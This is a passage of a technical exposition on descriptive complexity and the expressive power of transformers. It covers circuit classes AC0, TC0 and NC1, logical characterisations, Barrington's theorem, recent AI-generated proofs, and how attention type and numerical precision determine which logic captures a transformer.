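| Directed reachability | FO(TC) | complete for NL | up to n − 1 | log n |
| Same generation | FO(TC), on pairs | in NL | fewer than n² | 2 log n |
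| Word problem of S5 | FO(DTC) | complete for NC1 | n | log n |
| Alternating reachability | FO(LFP) | complete for P | up to n | no polylogarithmic method |
| Horn satisfiability | FO(LFP) | complete for P | up to n | no polylogarithmic method |

The table lists undirected reachability under L because of an algorithm Omer Reingold published in 2005. When Immerman wrote *Languages That Capture Complexity Classes*, the problem seemed to lie between L and NL, and he gave it its own operator, symmetric transitive closure. The logic and the class are weak predictors of the number of rounds here. The first five queries belong to three different classes, but all of them can be computed in a number of rounds proportional to log n.

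### When recursion stops by itself

Some recursive rules don't need more rounds on larger inputs. Suppose a shop can supply an item if it stocks the item, or if it is a wholesaler and some shop can supply the item. The rule is recursive because its second part uses the relation being defined. The first round finds what each shop stocks, the second adds every item stocked anywhere to what each wholesaler can supply, and the third adds nothing. The first-order formula "x stocks y, or x is a wholesaler and some z stocks y" defines the same relation without recursion.

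This rule is a program in Datalog, a database language of recursive "if" rules without negation or "for all". Datalog can still express queries complete for P (Chaudhuri and Kolaitis, 1997). A program is bounded if its recursion stops within the same fixed number of rounds on every finite structure. Writing out those rounds turns any bounded program into a first-order formula. Ajtai and Gurevich, in *Datalog vs First-Order Logic*, proved the converse, that if a first-order formula can express a Datalog program's query, the program is bounded. The converse follows easily from the compactness theorem if infinite structures count too, but the proof for finite structures is much harder.

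The equivalence does not extend to all fixed-point rules on every class of structures. Gregory McColm conjectured that if FO(LFP) can define no more than first-order logic on some class of finite structures, then every LFP rule stops after a bounded number of rounds on that class. Gurevich, Immerman and Shelah constructed counterexamples in *McColm's Conjecture*.

Binary addition shows that the equivalence can fail even for a Datalog program when the inputs are strings. Such a program can compute the carries from right to left. A position receives a carry if its right-hand neighbour has a 1 in both numbers, or if that neighbour has a 1 in at least one number and itself receives a carry. This can take about a million rounds for numbers with a million digits, yet Immerman's carry formula gives the same answer with two nested quantifiers. The theorem of Ajtai and Gurevich still holds, because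 it concerns queries on all finite structures, where "right-hand neighbour" could be any relation. On strings, a formula can use the order to describe a whole run of digits at once, so a query can be in first-order logic even if a recursive program for it needs more rounds on longer strings.

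## How order and counting change what is proved

The proofs that first-order logic cannot define reachability don't apply directly to transformers, because a transformer reads its tokens in order and can count by averaging over them. If the logic is given only order or only counting, it still provably cannot define reachability, though for different reasons. No one has proved that this remains true when the logic has both.

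### Order without counting

Even size becomes easy to define if formulas may use the order of the positions and arithmetic on them, through the statements x < y, x + y = z and x · y = z. A string with positions 0 to n − 1 has even length exactly when its last position is odd, which the formula ¬∃x (x + x = last) expresses.

This is the logic that defines exactly the problems in uniform AC0. Formulas turn into circuits as before, and each arithmetic statement becomes a constant because its truth depends only on the positions. In the other direction, a circuit with n^k gates is small enough for k-tuples of positions to name all its gates. Uniformity means here that a first-order formula can define which gates feed into which. If V₂(h) means that gate h on the second level outputs 1, then for an OR gate g on the third level

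V₃(g) = ∃h (h feeds g ∧ V₂(h)),

and for an AND gate it is ∀h (h feeds g → V₂(h)). A circuit of depth d takes d such definitions. Since d is constant, substituting each definition into the next produces a single first-order formula.

In the early 1980s Miklós Ajtai and, independently, Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser proved that parity is not in AC0. Furst, Saxe and Sipser set most of the input bits at random and leave the rest free. An OR gate that reads many bits almost certainly receives a 1, which fixes its output, and an AND gate that reads many bits almost certainly receives a 0. Each surviving gate near the input depends on only a few free bits, so one can rewrite an OR of small ANDs as an AND of small ORs. Two neighbouring levels then have the same kind of gate and merge, making the circuit one level shallower. After a constant number of repetitions, the circuit depends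 on only a few bits, while many more are still free. Flipping any free bit changes the parity, so the circuit cannot compute parity.

Johan Håstad later found nearly exactly how many gates a parity circuit needs at a given depth. At depth four, it needs about 2 to the power of the cube root of n, up to a constant factor in the exponent. These bounds hold for all circuits, uniform or not, so more complicated arithmetic on positions would not help. The encyclopedia article *TC (complexity)* notes that majority is not in AC0 either, so AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0.

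The parity theorem extends to reachability because one can draw any string of bits as a graph. For a string of length n, take two rows of points, (0,0) to (n,0) and (0,1) to (n,1), where the first number is the column and the second the row. A 0 at position i connects each point in column i to the next point in the same row, and a 1 connects it to the next point in the other row. In symbols,

E((i,b),(j,c)) holds exactly when j = i + 1 and either bit i is 0 and b = c, or bit i is 1 and b ≠ c.

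For 01101, the path from (0,0) goes through (1,0), (2,1), (3,0) and (4,0) to (5,1). It changes rows three times, once for each 1. In general, a path leads from (0,0) to (n,1) exactly when the string has an odd number of 1s.

If a first-order formula with order and arithmetic defined reachability, we could turn it into one for parity by replacing each variable with a pair and each E with the formula above. No such formula for parity exists, so these formulas cannot define reachability. This holds even for following a chain of pointers, because each point in this graph has at most one exit. The formulas cannot define connectivity either. If we add an edge between (n,0) and (0,0) and ignore directions, the graph is connected exactly when the number of ones is odd.

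### Counting without order

A logic without an order can have quantifiers such as "at least i points satisfy φ", and arithmetic on the counts. It can then express that a set has an even number of elements, which even FO(LFP) cannot do without an order, but it cannot define connectivity.

Lauri Hella adapted the Ehrenfeucht-Fraïssé game to prove such results. At each turn, Duplicator matches the points of A one-to-one with those of B, and Spoiler then chooses one of the matched pairs. The game is sensitive to counts because Duplicator must commit in advance to an answer for every possible pick. If seven points satisfy ψ in A and only six do in B, any matching must pair a point that satisfies ψ with one that does not, and Spoiler chooses that pair.

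Duplicator still wins on one long cycle against two cycles of half the length, if the cycles are long enough for the number of turns. The first matching can be arbitrary, since all points look alike and both graphs have the same number of them. After that, Duplicator matches the points near each earlier pick with the corresponding points near its partner, then matches the remaining points, which are equal in number. Hanf's theorem already compares how many points have each shape of neighbourhood, so counting doesn't help tell apart graphs that meet its condition. Leonid Libkin, Juha Nurmonen and others extended this locality to logics with arbitrary arithmetic on the counts.

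Kousha Etessami examined a case closer to ordered inputs in the 1990s. The points form a single line, each connected to the next, and the query is whether s comes before t. First-order logic with counting cannot answer it from the connections alone, because each point has at most two neighbours and the logic remains local. If formulas can also compare positions on the line, the query is just s < t. A transformer's input usually lists the points in an order unrelated to the line, as in the six-point example. Etessami showed that the query is complete for L, and nobody knows whether first-order logic with counting can answer it when given such an unrelated order.

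### Order and counting together

FO(M) is first-order logic with order, arithmetic and a majority quantifier, where Mx φ(x) means that at least half of all positions x satisfy φ. David Mix Barrington, Neil Immerman and Howard Straubing proved in 1990 that FO(M) defines exactly the problems in uniform TC0. The conversion is the same as for AC0, except that M becomes a majority gate.

A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are ones. Adding constant inputs lets it test whether at least k of n bits are ones, for any k from 1 to n. The gate takes the n bits and n − 1 constants, of which n − k are ones, so more than half of its 2n − 1 inputs are ones exactly when at least k of the bits are. For 01101 and k = 3, two of the four constants are ones, so five of the nine inputs are ones and the gate outputs 1. For k = 4, only four of the nine inputs are ones, so it outputs 0. The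 string therefore contains exactly three ones. A constant-depth circuit can compute parity by testing all k in parallel and checking whether the exact count is odd.

As a result, neither impossibility proof works for FO(M). One relies on parity being inexpressible, but FO(M) can express it. The other relies on elements having limited neighbourhoods, but the order makes every neighbourhood the whole structure. Researchers have translated several standard kinds of transformer into FO(M), so its limits are the ones that matter here.

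TC0 also contains problems that people normally solve step by step, such as long division. Researchers had constant-depth circuits for division for years before William Hesse showed in 2001 that a sufficiently simple procedure could generate them, which put division in uniform TC0. So the fact that people solve a problem step by step is poor evidence that it lies outside TC0.

### Barrington's theorem and S5

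The two-row graph for parity is easy for FO(M) because only the number of row changes matters, not where they occur. With five rows, each column can rearrange the rows in any of 120 ways, and the outcome depends on the order of the rearrangements. Finding where all five rows end up is the word problem of S5.

Barrington proved in 1986 that every problem in NC1 translates into this one. The result surprised many researchers, who had expected graphs of any fixed width to be too weak even to compute majority. The proof converts a circuit into a list of instructions. Each instruction reads one input bit and, depending on its value, contributes one of two rearrangements of five objects to a product. If the circuit outputs 0, the product leaves all five objects in place (the identity), and if it outputs 1, the product moves them around a ring (a five-cycle).

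1. For a single input bit, one instruction contributes the five-cycle if the bit is 1 and the identity if it is 0.
2. For NOT, multiply the product by the inverse of its five-cycle. An output of 1 now gives the identity, and an output of 0 gives the inverse, which is also a five-cycle.
3. For AND, let the lists for the two inputs produce α and β when their inputs are 1. Run the first list, then the second, then lists that produce the inverses of the first and second. If either input is 0, its contributions are the identity and the other input's contributions cancel. If both are 1, the product is αβα⁻¹β⁻¹.

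The last product must also be a five-cycle. Let α = (1 2 3 4 5), which sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and so on, with 5 going back to 1, and let β = (1 3 5 4 2). Performing α, β, α⁻¹ and β⁻¹ in that order sends 1 to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 4 and 4 to 1, which is a five-cycle. Relabelling the objects turns it into whichever five-cycle the next gate requires. OR needs no separate step because it can be built from AND and NOT.

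Each AND produces a list at most four times as long as the longer of its inputs' lists. NOT adds no instructions, because its extra factor merges into the last one. A circuit of depth c log₂ n therefore gives at most 4^(c log₂ n) = n^(2c) instructions, which is polynomial in n.

In a commutative group, αβα⁻¹β⁻¹ is always the identity, so the AND step fails. S3 and S4, the groups of rearrangements of three and four objects, are not commutative, but nesting such products a few levels deep always gives the identity. Mathematicians call groups with this property solvable, and the word problem of every finite solvable group is in TC0. S5 is not solvable, and the jump in difficulty from four objects to five comes from this difference rather than from the number of objects.

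Barrington, Immerman and Straubing showed that first-order logic with arithmetic and quantifiers for the group S5 defines exactly the problems in NC1. An S5 quantifier assigns a group element to each position according to which formulas hold there, multiplies the elements in order and tests the result. Their quantifiers could range over tuples of positions, but Dawar and Evans (2025) prove in *Characterizing NC1 with Typed Monoids* that quantifiers over single positions are enough. TC0 therefore equals NC1 if and only if formulas with the majority quantifier can define everything that the S5 quantifier can.

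S5 became the standard test partly because its inputs are so simple. They are plain strings over a fixed alphabet, and a finite automaton with 120 states solves the problem at any length. Yet a uniform TC0 method for it would put all of NC1 in TC0. Queries that are complete for larger classes would have larger consequences:

| If uniform TC0 contained | then it would equal |
|---|---|
| the word problem of S5 | NC1 |
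| following a chain of pointers, or undirected reachability | L |
| directed reachability | NL |
| alternating reachability, or Horn satisfiability | P |

The limit for S5 therefore depends on the strongest assumption, that TC0 differs from NC1, and the limit for alternating reachability depends on the weakest, that TC0 differs from P. If TC0 differs from NC1, it also differs from every larger class, but it could differ from a larger class and still equal NC1.

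### A proved gap, with far more iteration

Logarithmic memory is enough to evaluate any uniform TC0 circuit. To evaluate a majority gate, a machine goes through the gate's inputs one at a time and counts the 1s. It stores the gate's name, the position of the current input and the count, which take about log n bits each. If an input comes from another gate, the machine evaluates that gate in the same way before it continues. For a circuit of constant depth d, it never stores more than d such records at once, so uniform TC0 lies inside L.

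PSPACE, the class of problems that an ordinary machine solves with polynomial memory, is strictly larger than L. The proof is by diagonalisation. A machine with more memory takes the description of a log-memory machine as input, simulates that machine on the same description and gives the opposite answer. No log-memory machine can solve the resulting problem, because each gives the wrong answer on its own description.

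Partial fixed-point logic, FO(PFP), defines exactly the problems in PSPACE on ordered structures. Its operator applies a rule repeatedly, as LFP does, but the rule may remove tuples as well as add them. The result is the relation reached when a round changes nothing, or the empty relation if the rounds cycle forever.

Such a rule can run for an exponential number of rounds. Read a set R of positions as a binary number, where position 0 is the lowest digit and membership in R means a 1. The rule

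R(x) := ∀y R(y) ∨ (R(x) ↔ ¬∀y (y < x → R(y)))

adds one in every round. It flips the digit at x exactly when all lower digits are 1, and it stops when every digit is 1. With three positions it takes seven rounds, and with 30 it takes more than a billion. A least fixed point over single positions would stop after at most 30.

FO(PFP) therefore defines queries that FO(M) cannot. One example is whether a quantified Boolean formula is true. Such a formula can have any number of variables, as in "for every p there is a q such that p or q, but not both". This problem is complete for PSPACE, so it lies outside both L and uniform TC0. The diagonalisation also gives a problem outside L that needs only about (log n)² bits of memory. But nobody has shown that any problem of this kind is in P, which contains reachability, alternating reachability and the S5 word problem.

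### How close a proof is

As of early December 2026, no one has proved that uniform TC0 differs from NC1, L, NL or P.

Without the uniformity requirement, researchers know even less. NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a machine can guess and check in exponential time, is much larger than P. As of August 2026, researchers had not settled whether TC0 circuits can solve all of NEXP, according to *Push the ACC0 lower-bound frontier below NQP*, an entry in an online list of open problems.

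Known lower bounds for threshold circuits, whose gates compare a weighted sum of their inputs with a fixed number, are much smaller than the polynomial sizes that TC0 allows. At depth two, Chen, Tal and Wang (2026), in *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*, proved that a function needs about n^2.5 gates, where earlier bounds were below n². As far as anyone knows, that function is far harder to compute than anything in P. For greater depths, the best bounds are barely above linear. Hatami, Hoza and colleagues (2022), in *Depth-d Threshold Circuits vs. Depth-(d + 1) AND-OR Trees*, give a function that an AND-OR tree of depth d + 1 computes with a linear number of wires, while threshold circuits of depth d need more than n^(1+γ) wires, where γ shrinks exponentially as d grows.

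But a slightly better bound of this kind could be enough to separate TC0 from NC1. In the parity bound, the amount by which the exponent exceeds 1 shrinks by a factor of about 2.4 with each extra level. Lijie Chen and Roei Tell showed in 2019 that it would be enough to prove, for a suitable NC1-complete function, bounds in which this factor is arbitrarily close to 1. The random restrictions used for parity cannot give such bounds, because parity itself has threshold circuits nearly as small as its bound allows.

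The natural proofs barrier of Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich is a more general obstacle. Proofs that use methods like random restrictions also yield an efficient test that distinguishes functions with small circuits from random functions. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some functions in TC0 look random to every efficient test, so no proof of this type can show that a problem lies outside TC0.

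### The AI-generated proofs of autumn 2026

On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which complexity theorists had sought since the late 1970s. The permanent of an n × n matrix is a sum of products, each taking one entry from every row and column. Anthropic's proof shows that circuits built from addition and multiplication need size at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) to compute the permanent, for some constant c > 0. This bound grows faster than any polynomial. The determinant differs only in the signs of the products, but polynomial-size circuits can compute it. Both proofs end in a diagonalisation, and *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that this should let them avoid the natural proofs barrier.

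However, circuits that add and multiply numbers may be much weaker than circuits that work on bits. *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of the theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, stresses that the result therefore implies no separation of ordinary complexity classes. Eric Allender had already proved something similar for uniform TC0 in the 1990s, when he showed that it does not contain the permanent. The permanent is at least as hard as any problem in NP, so we can't infer anything from its difficulty about the S5 word problem or reachability, which are in P. A proof that P ≠ NP would not settle those cases either.

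OpenAI's proof that L = RL = BPL shows that random choices don't let a machine with logarithmic memory solve more problems. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) reports that the first version had no computer-checked proof, but that OpenAI soon posted one in Lean. RL, which allows random choices with one-sided error, lies between L and NL. Proving that it equals L doesn't settle whether TC0 equals L or whether L equals NL.

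A third result, in the *OpenAI Math Collection*, separates choiceless counting from P. Choiceless computations can build sets out of the input's elements and count them, but they cannot pick one of several indistinguishable elements. Logicians had hoped that such computations might capture P on structures without an order, but the new proof shows that they do not. With an order, there is always a first element to pick, and FO(LFP) already captures P. The result therefore does not help answer the question about transformers.

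The newest result is a lower bound on the size of ordinary circuits, not their depth. Faisal's *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (2026) recounts that Or Zamir and Ryan Williams found it in OpenAI's November paper on matrix multiplication. Deciding whether all entries of a list are different takes a circuit of size at least n times a power of log n; earlier bounds for problems of this kind were only linear. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a type of tensor network, and Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) adds a Lean proof that the bound carries over to Boolean circuits. But this query can be stated in first-order logic ("no two positions hold the same entry"), so for entries of about log n bits it is in AC0. It is therefore in all the classes compared here, which allow circuits of any polynomial size.

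A widely used conjecture also turned out to be false in autumn 2026. The exponential-time hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, takes time 2^(cn) for some c > 0, where n is the number of variables. OpenAI refuted it in October with a faster algorithm. Many other hardness results depended on the hypothesis, though Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that its failure does not make them false. Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation, and raised it to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP result. If TC0 turned out to equal NC1, FO(M) could express the S5 word problem, but it still could not express directed reachability unless NC1 also equalled NL.

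## Turning a transformer into a formula, precision by precision

Nobody has proved that FO(M) cannot define reachability. That gap matters for a forward pass only if describing the transformer requires a logic as strong as FO(M). Some kinds of transformer can be described in much weaker logics. Which logic is needed depends mainly on how attention works and how many bits the model uses for each number.

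Theorists distinguish three kinds of attention. Softmax attention, which practical models use, gives every position some weight. Averaging hard attention divides the weight equally among the positions that tie for the highest score, and unique hard attention puts all the weight on one of them, the leftmost or the rightmost.

### One layer at logarithmic precision

*A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that every log-precision softmax transformer has an equivalent FO(M) sentence, one that gives the same yes-or-no answer on every input of every length. The transformer's weights stay the same at all lengths, and only the number of bits in its calculations grows, as c log₂ n for an input of n tokens and some constant c. With c = 2, an input of a million tokens allows about 40 bits per number.

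Their proof converts the transformer into a threshold circuit and then uses the equivalence of uniform TC0 and FO(M), but the steps are easier to follow as formulas. A formula is either true or false, so it has to represent a number bit by bit. Let H(i,b) be true when bit b of a certain entry of the vector at position i is 1. A vector has a fixed number of entries, and each gets its own formula. The bit index b is a variable that ranges over positions, as i does, and all but the shortest inputs have more positions than a number has bits, so the same formula H works for 20-bit and 40-bit numbers. The numbers are in floating point, so each has a significand (its digits) and an exponent (the power of two that scales them).

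Before the first layer, H depends only on the token at position i and on i itself. A formula can treat each token as a separate case and add the position encoding, which Merrill and Sabharwal require to be computable in time proportional to log n. The remaining step is to turn formulas for a layer's input vectors into formulas for its output vectors.

The score for positions i and j takes a fixed number of multiplications and additions, each on two numbers of about log n bits. *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, an earlier paper by Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), uses the fact that c log₂ n bits have only n^c possible combinations, so a circuit of polynomial size can contain a complete table of results for any function of them. In logic, a tuple of c positions can stand for any of the n^c values, and formulas can already add and multiply positions. The scores therefore need no majority quantifiers.

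Softmax then takes the exponential of each score x. This equals 2ᵏ · eʳ, where k is the number of times ln 2 (about 0.693) goes into x, and r is the remainder. For x = 3, k is 4 and r is about 0.227, so e³ is about 16 × 1.255, or 20.1. In floating-point form, the factor 2ᵏ only changes the exponent, and eʳ is again a function of about log n bits.

Next, the layer adds up the exponentials for all positions j, and this is where counting becomes necessary. One can add many numbers at once by counting the 1s in each binary column:

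Σⱼ vⱼ = Σ_b 2ᵇ · (number of positions j where bit b of vⱼ is 1)

A formula can add many binary numbers by counting the 1s in each column. For example, 5, 3, 6 and 7 are 101, 011, 110 and 111 in binary. Each column contains three 1s, so the sum is 3·1 + 3·2 + 3·4 = 21. Majority quantifiers can express "exactly k positions j have a 1 in column b", which gives the column totals. Each total has about log n digits and overlaps with few others, so ordinary first-order formulas can finish the addition. If the numbers have different exponents, the formula first shifts them to a common scale. Shifting can make the numbers polynomially long, but tuples of positions can index that many columns. In a model that generates text, the count at position i includes only positions j ≤ i.

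Dividing each exponential by the total gives the attention weights. Hesse's constant-depth division method provides a fixed formula for this step. The layer multiplies each weight by a transformed vector from position j and adds the results, again by counting columns.

The network that works on each position separately is simpler. Multiplying by a matrix combines a fixed number of entries, and replacing negative entries with zero takes one "and":

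R(i,b) = H(i,b) ∧ ¬N(i),

where N(i) is true when the entry is negative. Most transformers also rescale their vectors between these operations, by subtracting the mean of the entries and dividing by the length of the resulting vector. This requires a square root, which uniform TC0 circuits can compute too.

The second layer's formulas refer to bits that the first layer produces, and each reference can be replaced with the first layer's formula for that bit. Each layer adds a fixed number of nested quantifiers, so a transformer with a fixed number of layers becomes a single finite formula for inputs of any length. The transformer's answer is the sign of a weighted sum at one position, which can be expressed by one more formula of the same kind.

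In simple cases almost all of this arithmetic cancels out. Suppose a head gives every position the same score, averages a value that is 1 for the letter a and 0 for other letters, and the output tests whether the average is at least one half. The equivalent formula is Mi a(i). Merrill and Sabharwal give a slightly longer example,

Mi a(i) ∧ Mj b(j) ∧ ¬∃k ∃l (a(k) ∧ b(l) ∧ l < k),

which defines the strings over a and b that consist of some number of a's followed by equally many b's. The string aaaabbbb satisfies it. The string aaabbbbb fails because fewer than half of its letters are a's, and baaaabbb fails because a b comes before an a.

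The circuit version of the proof must also show that a simple procedure can generate the circuits. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) describes how researchers gradually tightened this condition, from arbitrary circuits to circuits that a machine can describe using logarithmic memory, and finally to circuits that it can describe in logarithmic time, the version that matches FO(M). Generating the circuits is easier because a transformer repeats the same components at every position. Merrill and Sabharwal pad each component's circuit to the same number of gates, a power of two, so that shifting a gate's binary number identifies the component it belongs to.

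The translation goes only from transformers to formulas. Merrill and Sabharwal believe that many FO(M) sentences have no equivalent transformer. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a converse by Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma, but it lets the vectors' size grow polynomially with the input's length. The theorem also implies that any such transformer's answer is one bit of a quotient a/b, where first-order formulas define the integers a and b from the input. Division is therefore about as hard as any problem these transformers can solve.

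### Raising the precision further

Transformers are defined with real numbers, which can be approximated more closely by using more bits. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) shows that softmax transformers remain in uniform TC0 even if the number of bits grows as any fixed power of n.

Tables of results would be too large at this precision, because n bits have 2ⁿ combinations. Chiang instead uses known TC0 circuits for adding, multiplying and dividing long numbers. For the exponential, he uses a power series with about as many terms as the numbers have bits, and the circuit computes all terms in parallel.

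Sums are harder because the exponents can be exponentially far apart, so writing the numbers at a common scale would take far too many bits. Chiang groups numbers with nearby exponents into blocks and adds up each block exactly. The gaps between blocks are so wide that only the block with the largest sum normally affects the rounded result. If that block's sum is exactly halfway between two representable numbers, the sign of the next-largest block sum determines which way to round.

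Averaging hard attention doesn't need rounding if the weights are fractions and the model doesn't rescale its vectors. Putting n fractions over a common denominator can make each about n times as long in bits, so after L layers the numbers may be n^L times as long as the position encodings. This is still polynomial in n because L is constant, and Chiang concludes that these transformers are in uniform TC0 with no approximation.

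Exact softmax attention produces irrational numbers, which no finite number of bits can represent. However, TC0 circuits can approximate the final output to within 2^(-p(n)) for any polynomial p, where n is the input length. They give the same answers as the exact transformer if its output always stays at least that far from the boundary between yes and no. Chiang acknowledges that such precision is far beyond anything practical, but the result means that rounding is not what keeps transformers inside TC0.

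Chiang illustrates the limit with Boolean formulas that contain only constants, such as (0 ∧ ¬1) ∨ (¬0 ∧ 1). A transformer can check that such a formula is well formed, which essentially means matching brackets. Deciding whether the formula is true is NC1-complete, like the S5 word problem, so no transformer of these kinds can do it unless TC0 equals NC1.

### Hard attention and first-order logic

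Unique hard attention cannot average, so the corresponding logic has no counting. In *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023) studied transformers without position encodings in which each position reads only the highest-scoring earlier position. These transformers recognise exactly the sets of strings that first-order logic can define using the order of positions but no arithmetic.

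Such sets are called star-free because regular expressions can describe them using union, concatenation and complement, without the star for "repeat any number of times". For example, the strings ab, abab, ababab and so on form a star-free set, because they are exactly the strings over a and b that start with a, end with b and never have the same letter twice in a row. The set of even-length strings of a's is not star-free.

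The proof goes through linear temporal logic, which describes strings from the viewpoint of one position at a time. Its main operator here is "since". Suppose the tokens are on, off and wait, and the question is whether a switch is on at position i. The formula "not off since on" is true when an on came earlier and no off has come after it. A single attention head can evaluate it by giving on and off the same high score and wait a low one, with ties going to the rightmost position. In the string

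on, wait, off, on, wait, wait

the last position reads position 4, finds on, and gets the answer "true". Every "since" formula works this way, so nested formulas need only a layer for each level of nesting.

For the opposite direction, Yang and colleagues show that only finitely many vectors can occur in such a transformer, whatever the input length, because each layer computes a position's new vector from just two vectors from the previous layer, its own and that of the position it attends to. A formula can therefore describe attention without arithmetic. Position i, with vector u, attends to an earlier position j, with vector v, if no position before i has a vector that scores higher for u than v does and no position between j and i has one that scores equally high. Expressing this condition takes only the order of positions and a few quantifiers.

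Small changes to a transformer's design change the corresponding logic. Practical models let a position attend to itself as well as to earlier ones. With only this kind of masking, hard attention cannot distinguish a letter from the same letter repeated, so it cannot recognise the language of strings ab, abab and so on. Sinusoidal position encodings with rational frequencies add expressive power. They repeat after a fixed number of positions, so they give the transformer each position's remainder modulo some number. The transformers then recognise exactly the regular languages in AC0, which include the strings of even length but not parity.

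Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022) proved in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* that unique hard attention without masking stays within AC0, even with arbitrary position encodings. These encodings can give each position a different vector, so the number of possible vectors is no longer constant. As Lin and Barceló explain, it is about n at first, n² after one layer, n⁴ after two and n⁸ after three. This is polynomial for any fixed number of layers, so about log n bits are enough to name a vector, and tables can hold all the scores. Finding the best position requires no counting, only the condition "there is a position j such that no position k scores higher".

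These transformers cannot solve everything in AC0, but they can recognise some non-regular languages. Lin and Barceló describe how the transformers recognise palindromes, using position encodings that effectively reorder the positions as 1, n, 2, n − 1 and so on, so that letters that must match become neighbours. The transformers cannot compute parity or majority, because both are outside AC0. Hao and colleagues show that transformers with averaging hard attention can compute majority, so averaging takes transformers beyond AC0.

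### What an average loses at constant precision

Softmax attention can also average, but numerical precision limits its accuracy. Suppose a program adds 1s one at a time in a floating-point format with a three-bit significand. The total stops at 8, because 9 needs four bits and rounds back to 8.

Suppose a head averages over 22 positions with equal scores, of which twelve hold the value 1 and ten hold 0. Every exponential is 1, and their total stops growing at 8, so each position receives the weight 1/8 instead of 1/22. The weighted sum of the twelve 1s rises in steps of 1/8 and stops growing at 1. With ten 1s and twelve 0s, the result is again 1, so the head's output does not show which value is in the majority.

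Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, use the fact that every floating-point format has some cap k beyond which additional copies of a number no longer change a sum, provided the program adds the numbers in increasing order. More digits can raise k but don't remove the cap.

Attention can also lose information because its weights become too small. Equal attention to n positions requires each weight to be 1/n, and a fixed format has a smallest positive number. Once 1/n is less than half that number, every weight rounds to zero and the head outputs zero. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate when this happens in common formats. An 8-bit format allows equal attention over 2,048 tokens, a standard 16-bit format over about 67 million, and bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a larger exponent range, over more than 10⁴⁰. In general, p bits allow at most 2^(2^p) nonzero weights,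 so equal attention at every length n requires the number of bits to grow at least as fast as log log n.

### Three logics for constant precision

Different assumptions about rounding lead to different logics. Chiang, Cholak and Pillay, in *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders*, assume that the model computes each average exactly and rounds only the result. All other operations take a fixed number of bits to a fixed number of bits, so a formula can list every case. The averages require counting. The resulting logic, FOC[+;MOD], can count the positions that satisfy a condition, add and compare these counts, and test a position's remainder modulo a fixed number, but it cannot compare two positions. For example,

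∃x (exactly x positions hold 0 ∧ exactly x positions hold 1)

is true of strings with equally many 0s and 1s.

The three authors show that every sentence of this logic reduces to a fixed list of linear comparisons between counts, so no sentence defines parity. As the number of 1s in a string of fixed length increases one by one, each comparison changes its truth value at most twice. The sentence's truth value therefore changes only a bounded number of times, while parity changes at every step. Remainders of positions don't help define parity, because all the added 1s can go to positions with the same remainder.

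FOC[+;MOD] cannot define reachability either. If M is a common multiple of the moduli used in a sentence, swapping two symbols M places apart never changes whether the sentence is true. In a graph written as a list of bits, such a swap can remove the only connection from s to t and add a useless one elsewhere. The three authors use a similar swap to show that the logic cannot define "some 0s followed by equally many 1s", which FO(M) can express, so FOC[+;MOD] is strictly weaker than FO(M). Merrill and Sabharwal attribute this failure to the limited reach of attention at fixed precision, but the swap argument suggests that the repeating position encodings are the cause, since the model assumes exact averages.

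Majority is different because a head can compute it by assigning +1 to each 1 and −1 to each 0, taking the exact average and rounding down. The result is negative exactly when the 0s outnumber the 1s. Majority is not in AC0, so constant precision does not keep a transformer inside AC0 if the rounding comes after the sum. Kolaitis and Sengupta list AC0 as the general bound for constant precision, but this bound requires rounding within the sum as well.

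In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, Li and Cotterell (2025) make that assumption for softmax transformers that have no position encodings and in which each position attends only to earlier ones. They find that these transformers have exactly the same expressive power as a temporal logic whose only temporal operator is "at some earlier position". The limits on averaging explain why the logic can express everything these transformers compute. Only a bounded number of attention weights can be nonzero, so a head's output depends on a bounded number of terms, and the logic can describe each of them.

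The other direction requires a transformer to evaluate "ψ was true at some earlier position" even when so many positions satisfy ψ that their weights vanish. Li and Cotterell solve this with two layers. In their example, a head works only if it attends to a single position, and ψ is true at positions 1, 3 and 5:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ψ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First head | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
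| ψ and first head | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second head, looking for the row above | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Either head | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first head fails from position 4 onwards, because two earlier positions now satisfy ψ. But this failure keeps the number of marked positions in the third row small enough for the second head to supply the missing answers.

The resulting class is much smaller than first-order logic with order. It corresponds to finite automata that never return to a state once they have left it. Such an automaton can check whether a string starts with a given letter but not whether it ends with one, because each new letter can change the answer.

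Li and Cotterell also trained transformers of this type on twelve languages. For each of the five languages inside the class, at least one run reached 100% accuracy, and no run did so for any of the seven outside it. These results match the theorem's prediction of which languages the models would learn. But the test strings had at most 500 symbols and the models used 32-bit numbers, so the weights never vanished and lost precision cannot explain the failures.

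A third bound also covers models with position encodings. London and Kanade show in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) that constant-precision transformers compute only part of AC0, and that adding polynomially many blank tokens lets them compute all of it. First-order formulas with order and arithmetic can therefore describe everything that uniform transformers of this kind compute. Constant-precision transformers also cannot compute parity, because parity is not in AC0.

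### The characterisations of 2026

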